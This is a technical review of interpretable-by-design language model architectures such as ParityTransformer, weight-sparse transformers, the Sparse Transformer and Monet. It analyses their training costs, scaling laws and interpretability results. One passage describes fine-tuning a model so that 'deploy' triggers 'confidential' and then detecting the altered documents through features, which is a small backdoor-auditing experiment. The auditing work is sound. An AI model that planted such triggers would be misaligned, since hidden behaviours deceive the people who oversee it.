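Index 5 gives (−½, ½, −½, ½) and index 3 gives (½, −½, −½, ½). These are perpendicular, since their dot product is zero. But index 2 (010) gives (½, −½, ½, −½), the opposite of index 5. Coefficients can be negative in this model, so one of those two indices is redundant. Eight vectors in four dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, whatever the seed matrix. More dimensions allow more perpendicular vectors, but a bad seed matrix can still produce redundant ones.

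Two sign vectors of length 1 have the dot product 1 − 2Δ/d, where Δ is the number of entries with different signs, so they are nearly perpendicular if they differ in about half their entries. By the parity rule, multiplying the signs of two vectors entry by entry gives the signs of a third vector in the same family, whose index has a 1 wherever the first two indices differ. In the example, 5 and 3 differ in their first two digits, and the products of their signs are −, −, +, +, which are the signs for index 6 (110). So instead of checking every pair, which would be slow, it is enough to check that every vector except the one for index 0 has about as many pluses as minuses.

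The theory of error-correcting codes has long studied families like this. Mack and colleagues use one called the Kloosterman code, after Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, suggested a coding-theory construction. In this code one entry is always positive, and a known theorem limits the difference between the numbers of pluses and minuses among the other entries to 2√d. Adding the remaining entry and dividing by d gives a limit on the overlap between any two different dictionary vectors:

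|φᵢ · φⱼ| ≤ 2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.06 for activations with 1,024 entries and 0.04 for activations with 2,048. The family has d² sign vectors, which is more than a million when d is 1,024. Two random sign vectors of that length would usually overlap by about 0.03, but the worst pair among 32,768 of them would overlap by nearly 0.2.

The first d dictionary vectors are an exception to the parity rule. They are the axes of the activation space, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and each overlaps every sign vector by exactly 1/√d.

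At d = 2,048, the seed matrix takes up less than 6 kilobytes, while a stored dictionary of 32,768 vectors would need 67 million numbers in every layer.

Limiting the overlap between each pair of sign vectors does not remove all interference. Suppose 48 features are active at equal strength in a model with d = 1,024. The dot product with one feature's sign vector also includes small contributions from the other 47. If those contributions have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.2 times the strength of one feature.

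The fixed vectors also restrict how the model can represent related concepts. A learned dictionary can give dogs and wolves similar vectors, but no two vectors in the fixed dictionary are similar, so related concepts can resemble each other only by sharing some of their active features.

### Finding the active features

The encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder. A feature's raw score is the dot product of its vector with the activation. Scoring every feature would take a lot of compute, so the model searches from the top of a hierarchy.

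The small three-level model has 131,072 features. The top level consists of the 1,024 axes, whose scores are the entries of the activation, and the model keeps the 16 strongest. Each of these has 256 children at the next level. The model scores those 4,096 children, keeps 32, scores their 8,192 children and keeps 64. This gives 112 active features after scoring about a tenth of the dictionary. The two-level models stop after the second level, with 48 active features out of 32,768.

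A parent's children are the indices you get by flipping certain fixed sets of its binary digits. For example, flipping the first two digits of 5 gives 3. In the four-entry case, flipping those two digits reverses the signs of entries 1 and 2 and leaves the others alone, whatever the starting index. The model can therefore multiply the activation by the parent's signs once and then score all the children with a single matrix that every parent shares. GPUs do this matrix multiplication very quickly.

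The hierarchy has no meaning before training, because Mack and colleagues choose the digits to flip at random. A child's vector is nearly perpendicular to its parent's, and the child is not a more specific version of the parent. But the search cannot reach a feature whose parents are all inactive, however well the feature matches the activation, so the model has to learn to use parents and children on the same tokens.

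In early experiments, as many as 90 per cent of the features died. Mack and colleagues fixed this by standardising each feature's score, subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Suppose one feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they now score 6 and 2, their standardised scores are 1 and 4, so the second is the stronger candidate. In these experiments, standardising eliminated dead features without forcing rare features to become common. The running statistics are the only part of the bottleneck that adapts to the model as it trains.

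The model selects features by the absolute value of their standardised scores, then sums their vectors using the signed scores as coefficients. It rescales the sum to the length of the original activation, which made training more stable. Standardising changes the relative strengths of the features, so the result is not the closest possible approximation to the activation, but the MLP learns to use it.

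A feature's positive and negative coefficients usually have unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues count each index as two features, one for each sign, in the interpretability tests.

### The auxiliary losses

Most of the models train on the next-token loss alone. One 1.3-billion-parameter model has two more losses:

L = L_next + 0.05 · L_var + 0.1 · L_rec

L_rec is the mean squared error between the bottleneck's input and output. Since the dictionary is fixed, training can reduce this error only by changing the model. L_var is the negative variance of a feature's coefficient over the tokens where the feature is active, averaged over features that are active often enough in a batch. It rewards features whose strength varies a lot.

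Mack and colleagues found in pilot runs that the variance loss improved sparse probing results, which measure whether single features track known concepts, and that the reconstruction loss improved automated interpretability scores. The variance loss may also have the unwanted effect of encouraging the model to put two unrelated concepts on one direction. Coefficients keep their signs, so a feature that is strongly positive for one concept and strongly negative for another has a very high variance.

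Adding both losses raised the final next-token loss from 2.808 to 2.842 nats. Mack and colleagues used the model trained with both losses for steering, circuit edits and SAEBench.

### The cost in tokens and time

Mack and colleagues trained all the ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The dense baselines have the same architecture without the bottlenecks, and were trained only until their loss was about the same as the ParityTransformers'. LAMBADA, in the table below, tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

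| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Next-token loss (nats) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, two levels | 20 | 2.808 | 31.1 |
| 1.3B, two levels, auxiliary losses | 20 | 2.842 | 26.4 |
| 1.3B, dense | 3.0 | 2.828 | 29.3 |
| 203M, three levels | 20 | 3.133 | 23.3 |
| 203M, two levels | 20 | 3.158 | 21.9 |
| 205M, dense | 2.13 | 3.135 | 22.9 |

The large ParityTransformer trained without auxiliary losses matches or beats its dense baseline on every measure of capability, but the large model with auxiliary losses and the small two-level model both do worse than their baselines on LAMBADA. Mack and colleagues nonetheless write that ParityTransformers in general match or beat the dense baseline on every measure.

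The ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens as the dense model at the large size and 9.4 times as many at the small size. Each token also takes longer to process. Multiplying the two overheads gives the total:

| Model | Token overhead | Slowdown per token | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.1 |
| 203M, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 203M, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19.3 |

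Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar capability "at the 1.3B parameter scale". The tables support only the factor of 8 at that scale. The factor of 14 matches the small two-level model, which did not quite reach its baseline's loss. The small three-level model did reach that loss, but it cost about 19 times as much to train as the baseline.

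Even these figures may be too low for the small model, because its dense baseline was stopped after 2.13 billion tokens of a 10-billion-token schedule, before the learning rate had started to fall. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss considerably. At the large size, Mack and colleagues trained one dense model on a schedule for 26 billion tokens and another on a schedule for 3.0 billion. The first took 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1 per cent of the ParityTransformer's loss, while the second got there by the end of its schedule. Finishing the schedule therefore cut the tokens needed by a factor of about 2.3. If the same held at the small size, the token overhead there would be about 21 instead of 9.4. The unfinished schedule also makes the apparent fall in overhead from the small model to the large one hard to interpret.

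There is also no dense model trained on 20 billion tokens for comparison. The longest large dense run for which Mack and colleagues report a stopping point ended at 6.82 billion tokens, and the completed one saw only 2.3 tokens per parameter, so a dense model trained on all 20 billion should end well below 2.828 nats. That gap would be the interpretability tax at equal data, and nobody has measured it. The matched losses show that a model with the bottleneck can reach 2.828 nats. It is not known whether the bottleneck would limit the model at lower losses.

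The absolute costs are modest. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer took about 160 hours of GPU time, which Mack and colleagues price at $640.

### The cost of a learned bottleneck in every layer

An alternative is to learn the dictionary together with the model, using a TopK bottleneck in every layer. Mack and colleagues measured how fast such models train on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, with the same dictionary sizes as the ParityTransformers. The table gives slowdowns relative to the dense model.

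| Model size and dictionary | ParityTransformer slowdown | Learned TopK slowdown | Parameters with learned TopK (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 32,768 features | 1.47 | 4.62 | 1.0 |
| Small, 131,072 features | 2.06 | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| Large, 32,768 features | 1.22 | 3.15 | 4.5 |
| Large, 131,072 features | 1.55 | Out of memory | 14.2 |

The largest learned version ran out of memory because Mack and colleagues kept a full copy of the model on every GPU. They did not try splitting the model across GPUs, the usual approach when a model is too large for one. Better software might also help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch's standard TopK routine was slow, and that searching for a threshold instead of sorting made it considerably faster.

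These measurements cover only speed. Mack and colleagues don't report the loss of a model trained with learned bottlenecks, which would be the most direct test of the hypothesis that a fixed dictionary is good enough. A learned dictionary could adapt to the model and might need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. In the large model with 32,768 features, it would reach that loss sooner if it cut the number of tokens by a factor of more than 2.6 (3.15 divided by 1.22). In the small model, the factor would have to exceed 3.1 with the smaller dictionary and 8 with the larger one.

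### Are the features interpretable?

Mack and colleagues compared layer 12 of the large ParityTransformer with two post-hoc SAEs on layer 12 of the dense baseline. One was a TopK SAE, and the other was a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

The ParityTransformer scored 0.802 on sparse probing, against 0.786 for the TopK SAE and 0.769 for the Matryoshka SAE. On automated interpretability it scored 0.796, below the TopK SAE's 0.859 and the Matryoshka SAE's 0.891. This gap is larger than the gain on sparse probing, and it remained despite the reconstruction loss that had improved the interpretability score in pilot runs. Going by this score, the post-hoc SAEs would be better for labeling features one by one.

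The ParityTransformer's clearest advantage was in feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls one feature the parent of another if it has to be active whenever the other is, as an animal feature should be whenever a dog feature is. A sparse dictionary can use one fewer active feature by building the animal direction into the dog vector and leaving the animal feature off, but the animal feature then has unexplained gaps. Matryoshka SAEs are a strong baseline because they had the least absorption among seven SAE designs in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* results at the usual levels of sparsity. The ParityTransformer did better, with almost no absorption.

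The dictionary's geometry probably explains much of this. When all dictionary vectors are fixed and nearly perpendicular, the vector for dogs cannot contain the vector for animals. This is a benefit of the design, but it does not show that the animal feature is easy to understand.

SAEBench also has tests that switch features off to remove particular information. The ParityTransformer scored well below both SAEs on the ones Mack and colleagues included. They point out that SAEBench does not recommend these tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, because the results are too noisy.

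### Editing and steering

Since random baselines can do well on the usual tests, Mack and colleagues also checked how easily editing a few features could change the model's predictions. They took pairs of prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that", which lead the model to predict different pronouns. For one prompt in each pair, a greedy search edited up to four of the 48 active features, each time choosing the change that brought the activation closest to the other prompt's. An edit succeeded if the model then ranked the other prompt's answer above the original one.

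They ran this on pronouns, on choosing a later year in a sentence like "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", and on identifying which of two named people receives an object. ParityTransformer features needed fewer edits than features from four kinds of post-hoc SAE on all three tasks. The year results come from only 17 to 23 pairs of prompts per run, because the model got half of the original prompts right.

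The method counts edits in a way that favours the ParityTransformer. One edit to its code can replace an active feature with another. The same replacement takes two edits in an SAE, because each edit changes the strength of a single feature.

For pronouns, Mack and colleagues also edited the two models at different layers, layer 6 in the ParityTransformer and layer 1 in the dense model. They chose each layer by replacing the model's activity at every token, but then made the feature edits at the final token only. By layer 1, attention has had little chance to carry the word "nurse" to the end of the prompt, so the final token may hold little information about it for an edit to change. On the task with the two names, they edited both models at layer 11, and the ParityTransformer's advantage was smallest on that task. Mack and colleagues attribute the small advantage to the task depending mainly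 on attention. Comparing the models at matched depths could separate the two explanations.

In the steering test, a language model rated how much of a target concept appeared in generated text and how fluent the text was, each from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer averaged about 0.23 for the concept, compared with about 0.18 for the SAE, and its text lost less fluency as the steering became stronger. Both concept scores are low, since the judge was instructed to give 0.5 for very subtle hints of the concept. Unless Mack and colleagues rescaled the scores, neither method shifted the text much toward the concept on average.

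They steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at one because they found that each worked better that way. Small changes at many layers work well in the ParityTransformer because each bottleneck keeps only the strongest features and can discard noise from earlier edits. The comparison measures how well each complete system steers and doesn't establish whether one feature is better than another.

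One experiment compares both kinds of feature on the same model. Mack and colleagues fine-tuned the small ParityTransformer on text in which the word "deploy" led to "confidential", then tried to find 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 ordinary ones by matching features. The built-in features did about as well as those of SAEs trained on all 12 layers, and particularly well in later layers, although precision was low for both. The main advantage of the built-in features here is that they need no further training.

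### What bypasses the bottleneck

Attention layers still read the full residual stream, so they can use information that the sparse code omits. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before attention, but the loss was similar and the features looked worse, so they used it only before MLPs. They argue that an MLP resembles a very wide network with few units active at once, which is the structure the bottleneck imposes, and that researchers know less about how to decompose attention.

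In a standard transformer, the MLPs hold about two-thirds of each layer's weights, so the bottlenecks cover the input to a large part of the model. But the MLP's weights are still dense, and each active feature can affect thousands of neurons, so a researcher who knows every feature an MLP received on a given token still has to find out how the MLP combined them.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A more demanding approach makes the weights sparse as well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at various points in the model.

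The benefit is that a person can follow a whole computation. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues removed every part of the model not needed for that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

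They estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware, because the fast units in a GPU multiply solid blocks of numbers and cannot skip zeros scattered at random. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. Training is also still partly dense, because deciding which zero weights to bring back requires calculating their gradients.

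The ParityTransformer's overhead of roughly 8 to 19 times is far smaller, and the difference is even larger once training is over. Most of its overhead comes from extra training tokens, which don't slow the model down when it is used. If generation slows by about the same factor as training does per token, generating text would take 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as with a dense model. The two overhead estimates come from different kinds of text and different measures of capability, though, so the ratio between them is only rough. The ParityTransformer also leaves the connections inside its MLPs dense, so the two models don't offer the same benefits.

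Later work has improved weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a model by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer and recovers more of the capability lost to sparsity than a fully sparse model does. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), weight-sparse training still needs much more compute than ordinary training, and models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights are difficult to keep interpretable.

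Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one, and their method is closer to joint training than the ParityTransformer is. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge works like an SAE on the dense model, except that its coefficients have to match the sparse model's activations. The training objective combines the next-token loss, the translation error in both directions, and the change in the dense model's predictions when a bridge switches from one model to the other partway through. The dictionary and the sparse model therefore adapt to each other, while the dense model stays fixed.

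In a test with two 4-layer models, Gao and colleagues changed a sparse-model channel that tracks the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe these results as preliminary.

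## The Sparse Transformer, whose MLP layer is itself the dictionary

The ParityTransformer gives every MLP a sparse input, but the MLP still spreads that input over thousands of neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes the neurons sparse instead. Its language model has very wide MLP layers, and on each token a layer keeps only its K most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The neurons are the features, so there is no separate autoencoder.

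### Keys and values

The layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Each neuron has a key, which is its row of V_in, and a value, which is its column of V_out. The dot product of the key with the input sets the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its value by that activation and adds the result to the output.

Suppose K = 2, the input is (3, 4) and three neurons have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their activations are 3, 4 and 7. The layer drops the 3 and outputs four times the second neuron's value plus seven times the third's. The values can be any vectors, so the sum does not have to resemble (3, 4).

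Apart from the missing constants, these are the equations of a TopK SAE, with the keys as encoder and the values as dictionary. Unlike an SAE, the Sparse Transformer has nothing to reconstruct, because it never computes a dense version of the output. It therefore has no reconstruction error, no splice loss increase and no coefficient α to tune. The next-token loss trains the keys and values together with everything else. This is the limiting case of joint training, because the dictionary is part of the model's weights and so always matches the model.

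Attention, the residual stream and the weights stay dense. Before the last of the five MLPs, the stream at one position contains up to 32 value vectors from earlier layers (at K = 8), the token's embedding and the outputs of five attention layers. Each key's activation depends on this whole mixture. A researcher therefore knows exactly what an MLP added to the stream but still has to work out what in the stream activated its keys, which is the reverse of the situation in the ParityTransformer. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer that applies TopK to the hidden states themselves.

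### An argument that sparsity is not enough

Researchers at Anthropic had already tried to make neurons interpretable by making activations sparse, but abandoned the approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

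They explain this with a small example. Four situations are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on in the first two situations, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Minimising the next-token loss therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

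Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning. They added that squared error doesn't necessarily favor neurons with several meanings, which is a reason to keep a reconstruction loss. The Sparse Transformer has no reconstruction loss, so their objection applies to it directly.

But the example depends on neurons being scarce. With four neurons, each could represent one situation and the loss would fall to zero. So whether a sparse MLP ends up with readable neurons should depend on how many it has relative to the number of distinctions that help predict the text. The Sparse Transformer has many neurons and is trained on very simple text.

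### What width and sparsity do to the loss

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, the children's stories that Tamkin and colleagues also used. Each has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and each saw about 4.9 billion tokens. The grid combines seven MLP widths, from 1 to 64 times the width of the stream, with four values of K (8, 16, 32 and 64) and a dense version without TopK. The next-token loss on held-out stories roughly follows

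loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width multiplier. The R² is 0.944, meaning that the formula accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation in loss across the grid. Doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6 per cent, and halving K raises it by 1 per cent.

Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3.2 per cent (a factor of 8^0.015), or roughly 0.045 nats at the losses these models reach. The MLP has to be about 2.3 times as wide (a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038)) to cancel that rise. This factor is 3.0 if both exponents lie at the unfavourable ends of their 95 per cent confidence intervals, and 1.9 if both lie at the favourable ends.

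This example understates the extra computation that sparsity requires, because it starts from a model that is already sparse. The paper's main model has M = 32 and K = 8, while an ordinary dense transformer reaches the same loss with M = 4. The sparse model's MLPs are therefore eight times as wide, with about 21 million weights instead of 2.6 million. The sparse layer also has to compute every activation to find the eight largest, so even if software then skips the unused values, the sparse MLPs do about four times as much computation per token as the dense ones.

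Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models widen their MLPs 8 to 64 times without a matching rise in compute. A small router selects a few blocks of neurons, and the model computes only those. The Sparse Transformer does not skip neurons this way, though larger models with sparse experts, such as Monet, do.

The law is also less exact than its R² suggests. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half as large as the effect of cutting K from 64 to 8. The formula also has no constant term, which implies that a wide enough model would predict text perfectly, so the law must fail somewhere beyond the grid.

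The 35 runs covered each combination of width and K once, all with the same random seed and data order. Sharing the data order makes the comparison fairer, but single runs can't show how much the loss would change with another seed. The confidence intervals don't measure this either, since they describe the scatter around the curve. Still, the loss falls steadily as width and the share of active neurons grow, and it probably wouldn't if the noise were as large as the differences between neighbouring models.

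Dead neurons also limit width. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers reinitialised any neuron that had been active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million. Even so, at M = 64, 22.9 per cent of the neurons were dead (active on fewer than one token in a million) with K = 8, and 15.7 per cent with K = 16. At M = 32 and K = 8, only 3.5 per cent were dead, so they chose this model for everything that follows. According to the law, extra width compensates for a small K, but the most neurons die when the two are combined.

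### Interpretability of single neurons

For the automated interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons at random from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
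| Dense, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the sparse model) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The paper describes the gap as a 43 per cent improvement on the dense model with the same loss, but the sparse model's score is 3.5 times as far above the guessing level of 0.5. Width alone explains little of the gap, since the dense model of equal width reaches only 0.667. The result is also evidence against the strong form of Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, at least for text this simple.

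The test makes the neurons look better than they are, though, because it sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength and so rarely included weak activations. Like Lai's features, the neurons can respond to different things at different strengths. In the published examples for one neuron in the fourth layer, the strongest activations are on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At half strength, the neuron mostly responds to the word "a" that comes next, and at a tenth of full strength, it responds to words like "it" and "that" in unrelated sentences.

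A high score may also be too easy to get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary vectors of a post-hoc SAE close to their random starting values throughout training. Its features still scored 0.88 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE.

A more basic gap is that the *Sparse Transformer* paper uses only dense neurons as baselines. It doesn't report how SAE features from the loss-matched dense model score, which someone deciding whether to build sparsity into a model would want to know.

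### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

The main model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues looked for a small set of neurons that produces this prediction, adding neurons one at a time according to their effect on the prediction. They measured the set's faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" when every neuron outside the set is set to zero, divided by the original probability. Completeness is the same ratio when only the neurons in the set are set to zero, so a lower value is better.

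A set of 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Setting 11 random neurons to zero left the prediction almost unchanged. Some of the chosen neurons respond to words in the prompt, one represents a character's hunger, and some in the later layers promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

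For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95; the median was 12. Completeness was more uneven. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them left 90 per cent of the original probability. The model evidently has other ways to predict the same word, so a circuit that leaves them out is only one of several explanations.

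The search removes only MLP neurons and leaves every attention layer running, so the circuit shows that a hunger neuron matters but not how its information gets from "hungry" to the end of the sentence. Gao and colleagues, who studied weight-sparse transformers, also ran their search on dense models. The researchers here did not, so it is unclear how much of the circuit's compactness comes from TopK and how much from the predictability of children's stories. On each of the 16 prompts, the model gave one answer a probability above 0.8.

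### Transcoders

The Sparse Transformer has a second use. Because its dictionary is known, researchers can check whether post-hoc methods find it. Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE and a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed as a sparse substitute for a dense MLP. A transcoder T reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with the loss

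‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The model stays frozen, as with a post-hoc SAE. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each to study Alibaba's Qwen-3 models.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace features through MLPs. To find out how an SAE feature before a dense MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to follow thousands of neurons, and the answer changes with the input. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is

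(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for every input. The Sparse Transformer has the same property without extra training. The dot product of one neuron's value with a later neuron's key gives their direct connection, apart from rescaling by the normalisation layers.

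On ordinary models, transcoder features are at least as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found a clearer difference on Pythia-160M. A model given descriptions of the features recognised the passages that activated them 78.7 per cent of the time for transcoders and 70.2 per cent for SAEs. But splicing in the transcoder raised the next-token loss by 1.23 per cent, slightmore than the SAE's 1.10 per cent. Adding a linear map from the transcoder's input to its output reduced the increase to 0.73 per cent, probably because part of what a dense MLP does is close to linear and hard to express in a few features.

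### Looking for the known dictionary

The recovery test uses the middle layer of the main Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAE and the transcoder 8,192 features each and K = 8, the same as the layer. For each true value vector, they found the vector in the learned dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. They repeated the test with other settings, including BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number per token.

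| Sparsity method | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Neither method found the whole dictionary. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, because each true vector is scored on its closest match among them. The transcoder's average of 0.709 could mean either that it found about 62 per cent of the vectors exactly and matched the rest no better than chance, or that it was about 45 degrees off on every one.

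The dictionary probably misses some features because they are rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them when all were equally common, but only 43 per cent when a few were common and most were rare. The Sparse Transformer's neurons also vary a lot in how often they are active. Among the published examples, one is active on 0.45 per cent of tokens and another on 0.01 per cent.

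The SAE still reconstructed its target well, with a normalised squared error of 0.038, against 0.01 for the transcoder. It had the right number of features, the right sparsity and a target that was a sparse sum, but it learned mostly different vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, likewise found on large synthetic datasets that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the correct features.

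The *Sparse Transformer* paper finds the transcoder's success surprising, since the SAE receives its target as input and the transcoder has to predict it. But the transcoder's task is easier in one respect. If it learns the layer's own keys and values, its error is zero, because dot products with the input determine which eight neurons are active. An SAE that learned the correct values would still have to infer the active eight from their sum, and a one-step encoder can get that wrong, as it did with the two colours in the first section. A stronger encoder may not solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a more elaborate search led SAEs to fit the interference between features, which improved reconstruction without recovering the true features.

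The transcoder won in every setting with a different K or another sparsity method. These settings were meant to rule out an advantage from copying the layer's form. They change how many features stay on, but the transcoder still computes its activations from the MLP's input in nearly the same way as the layer does. A dense MLP doesn't compute its activations this way, and on dense MLPs Paulo and colleagues' plain transcoder did not beat the SAE on loss. So the size of the transcoder's lead may be specific to this model. The SAE's failure is harder to explain away, because its assumptions about the data were true.

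This is a reason to keep the dictionary trained jointly with the model. Lai's fresh SAEs were a sound test of whether the model had changed. But a fresh SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well and still represent them with different vectors from the ones the model computes with, so it may make a jointly trained model look less readable than it is.

The neurons are arguably not the only correct answer. If two neurons are nearly always active together, a single feature for their sum may be a good description, but the test would count it as a miss. The test also covers only one layer of one trained model. Its three seeds are for the SAEs and transcoders, which all use the same Sparse Transformer.

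### Packing the sparse layer back into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer's 8,192 sparse ones. Its normalised squared error was 0.078, and its neurons became mixtures of the sparse neurons. One combined four that deal with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

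About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each dense neuron's activity, while each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense ones. Each number largely follows from the other, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones. The weights are more informative. A dense neuron's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the weighted average of the vectors of the sparse neurons that accounted for its activity, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

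This illustrates what the extra width provides, since 1,024 is also the MLP width of the dense model with the same loss. It doesn't prove that ordinary training packs features in this way, because the dense layer was trained to copy a layer that already had sparse features.

### What children's stories leave out

TinyStories has a small vocabulary and a few stock plots, and the neurons reflect this. One responds to the lesson at the end of a story, another to loud noises, and another to phrases like "tired from playing". Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small, trained on this text, cannot represent much world knowledge or abstract reasoning. They suggest training a larger model along the same trade-off between width and sparsity.

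If the law holds, it would help predict that model's loss, but not whether its neurons would stay readable. General web text contains far more distinctions that are useful for prediction. Unless the width grows to match, neurons will become scarce again, and Bricken and colleagues' example suggests that the next-token loss would then favour neurons with several meanings. At M = 64, dead neurons already offset part of the added width.

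Scoring more models in the existing grid could answer a smaller version of this question. Korznikov and colleagues report an interpretability score for only one of the 28 sparse models, so it is not known whether K = 64 gives equally interpretable neurons at a lower loss, or at what width the neurons start to mix concepts. They have released all 35 models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training.

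## Monet and other larger models with sparse units trained in from the start

Some models larger than the Sparse Transformer divide their MLPs into experts and are trained on general web text instead of children's stories. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) pretrained such models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. They describe their method as building sparse dictionary learning into mixture-of-experts pretraining.

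### Experts and routing

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with N smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router takes the dot product of the activation x with one vector per expert, keeps the k largest results and turns them into weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The layer outputs

Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts, where Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢσ(Uᵢx)

Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the expert's weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The weights gᵢ resemble an SAE's coefficients, except that each multiplies a small network's output instead of a fixed vector. The next-token loss trains the router and experts together, and, as in the Sparse Transformer, there is no reconstruction target.

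Most mixture-of-experts models have few experts, and each covers many unrelated subjects. Park and colleagues wanted enough experts for each to specialise, but storing that many takes a lot of memory. They calculate that a million experts with one neuron each, in a model of width 2,048, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Monet stores two sets of 512 parts in each layer and makes an expert by combining any part from one set with any part from the other. This gives 512², or 262,144, experts, while the parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

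In the horizontal decomposition, one part is an expert's first layer and the other is its second:

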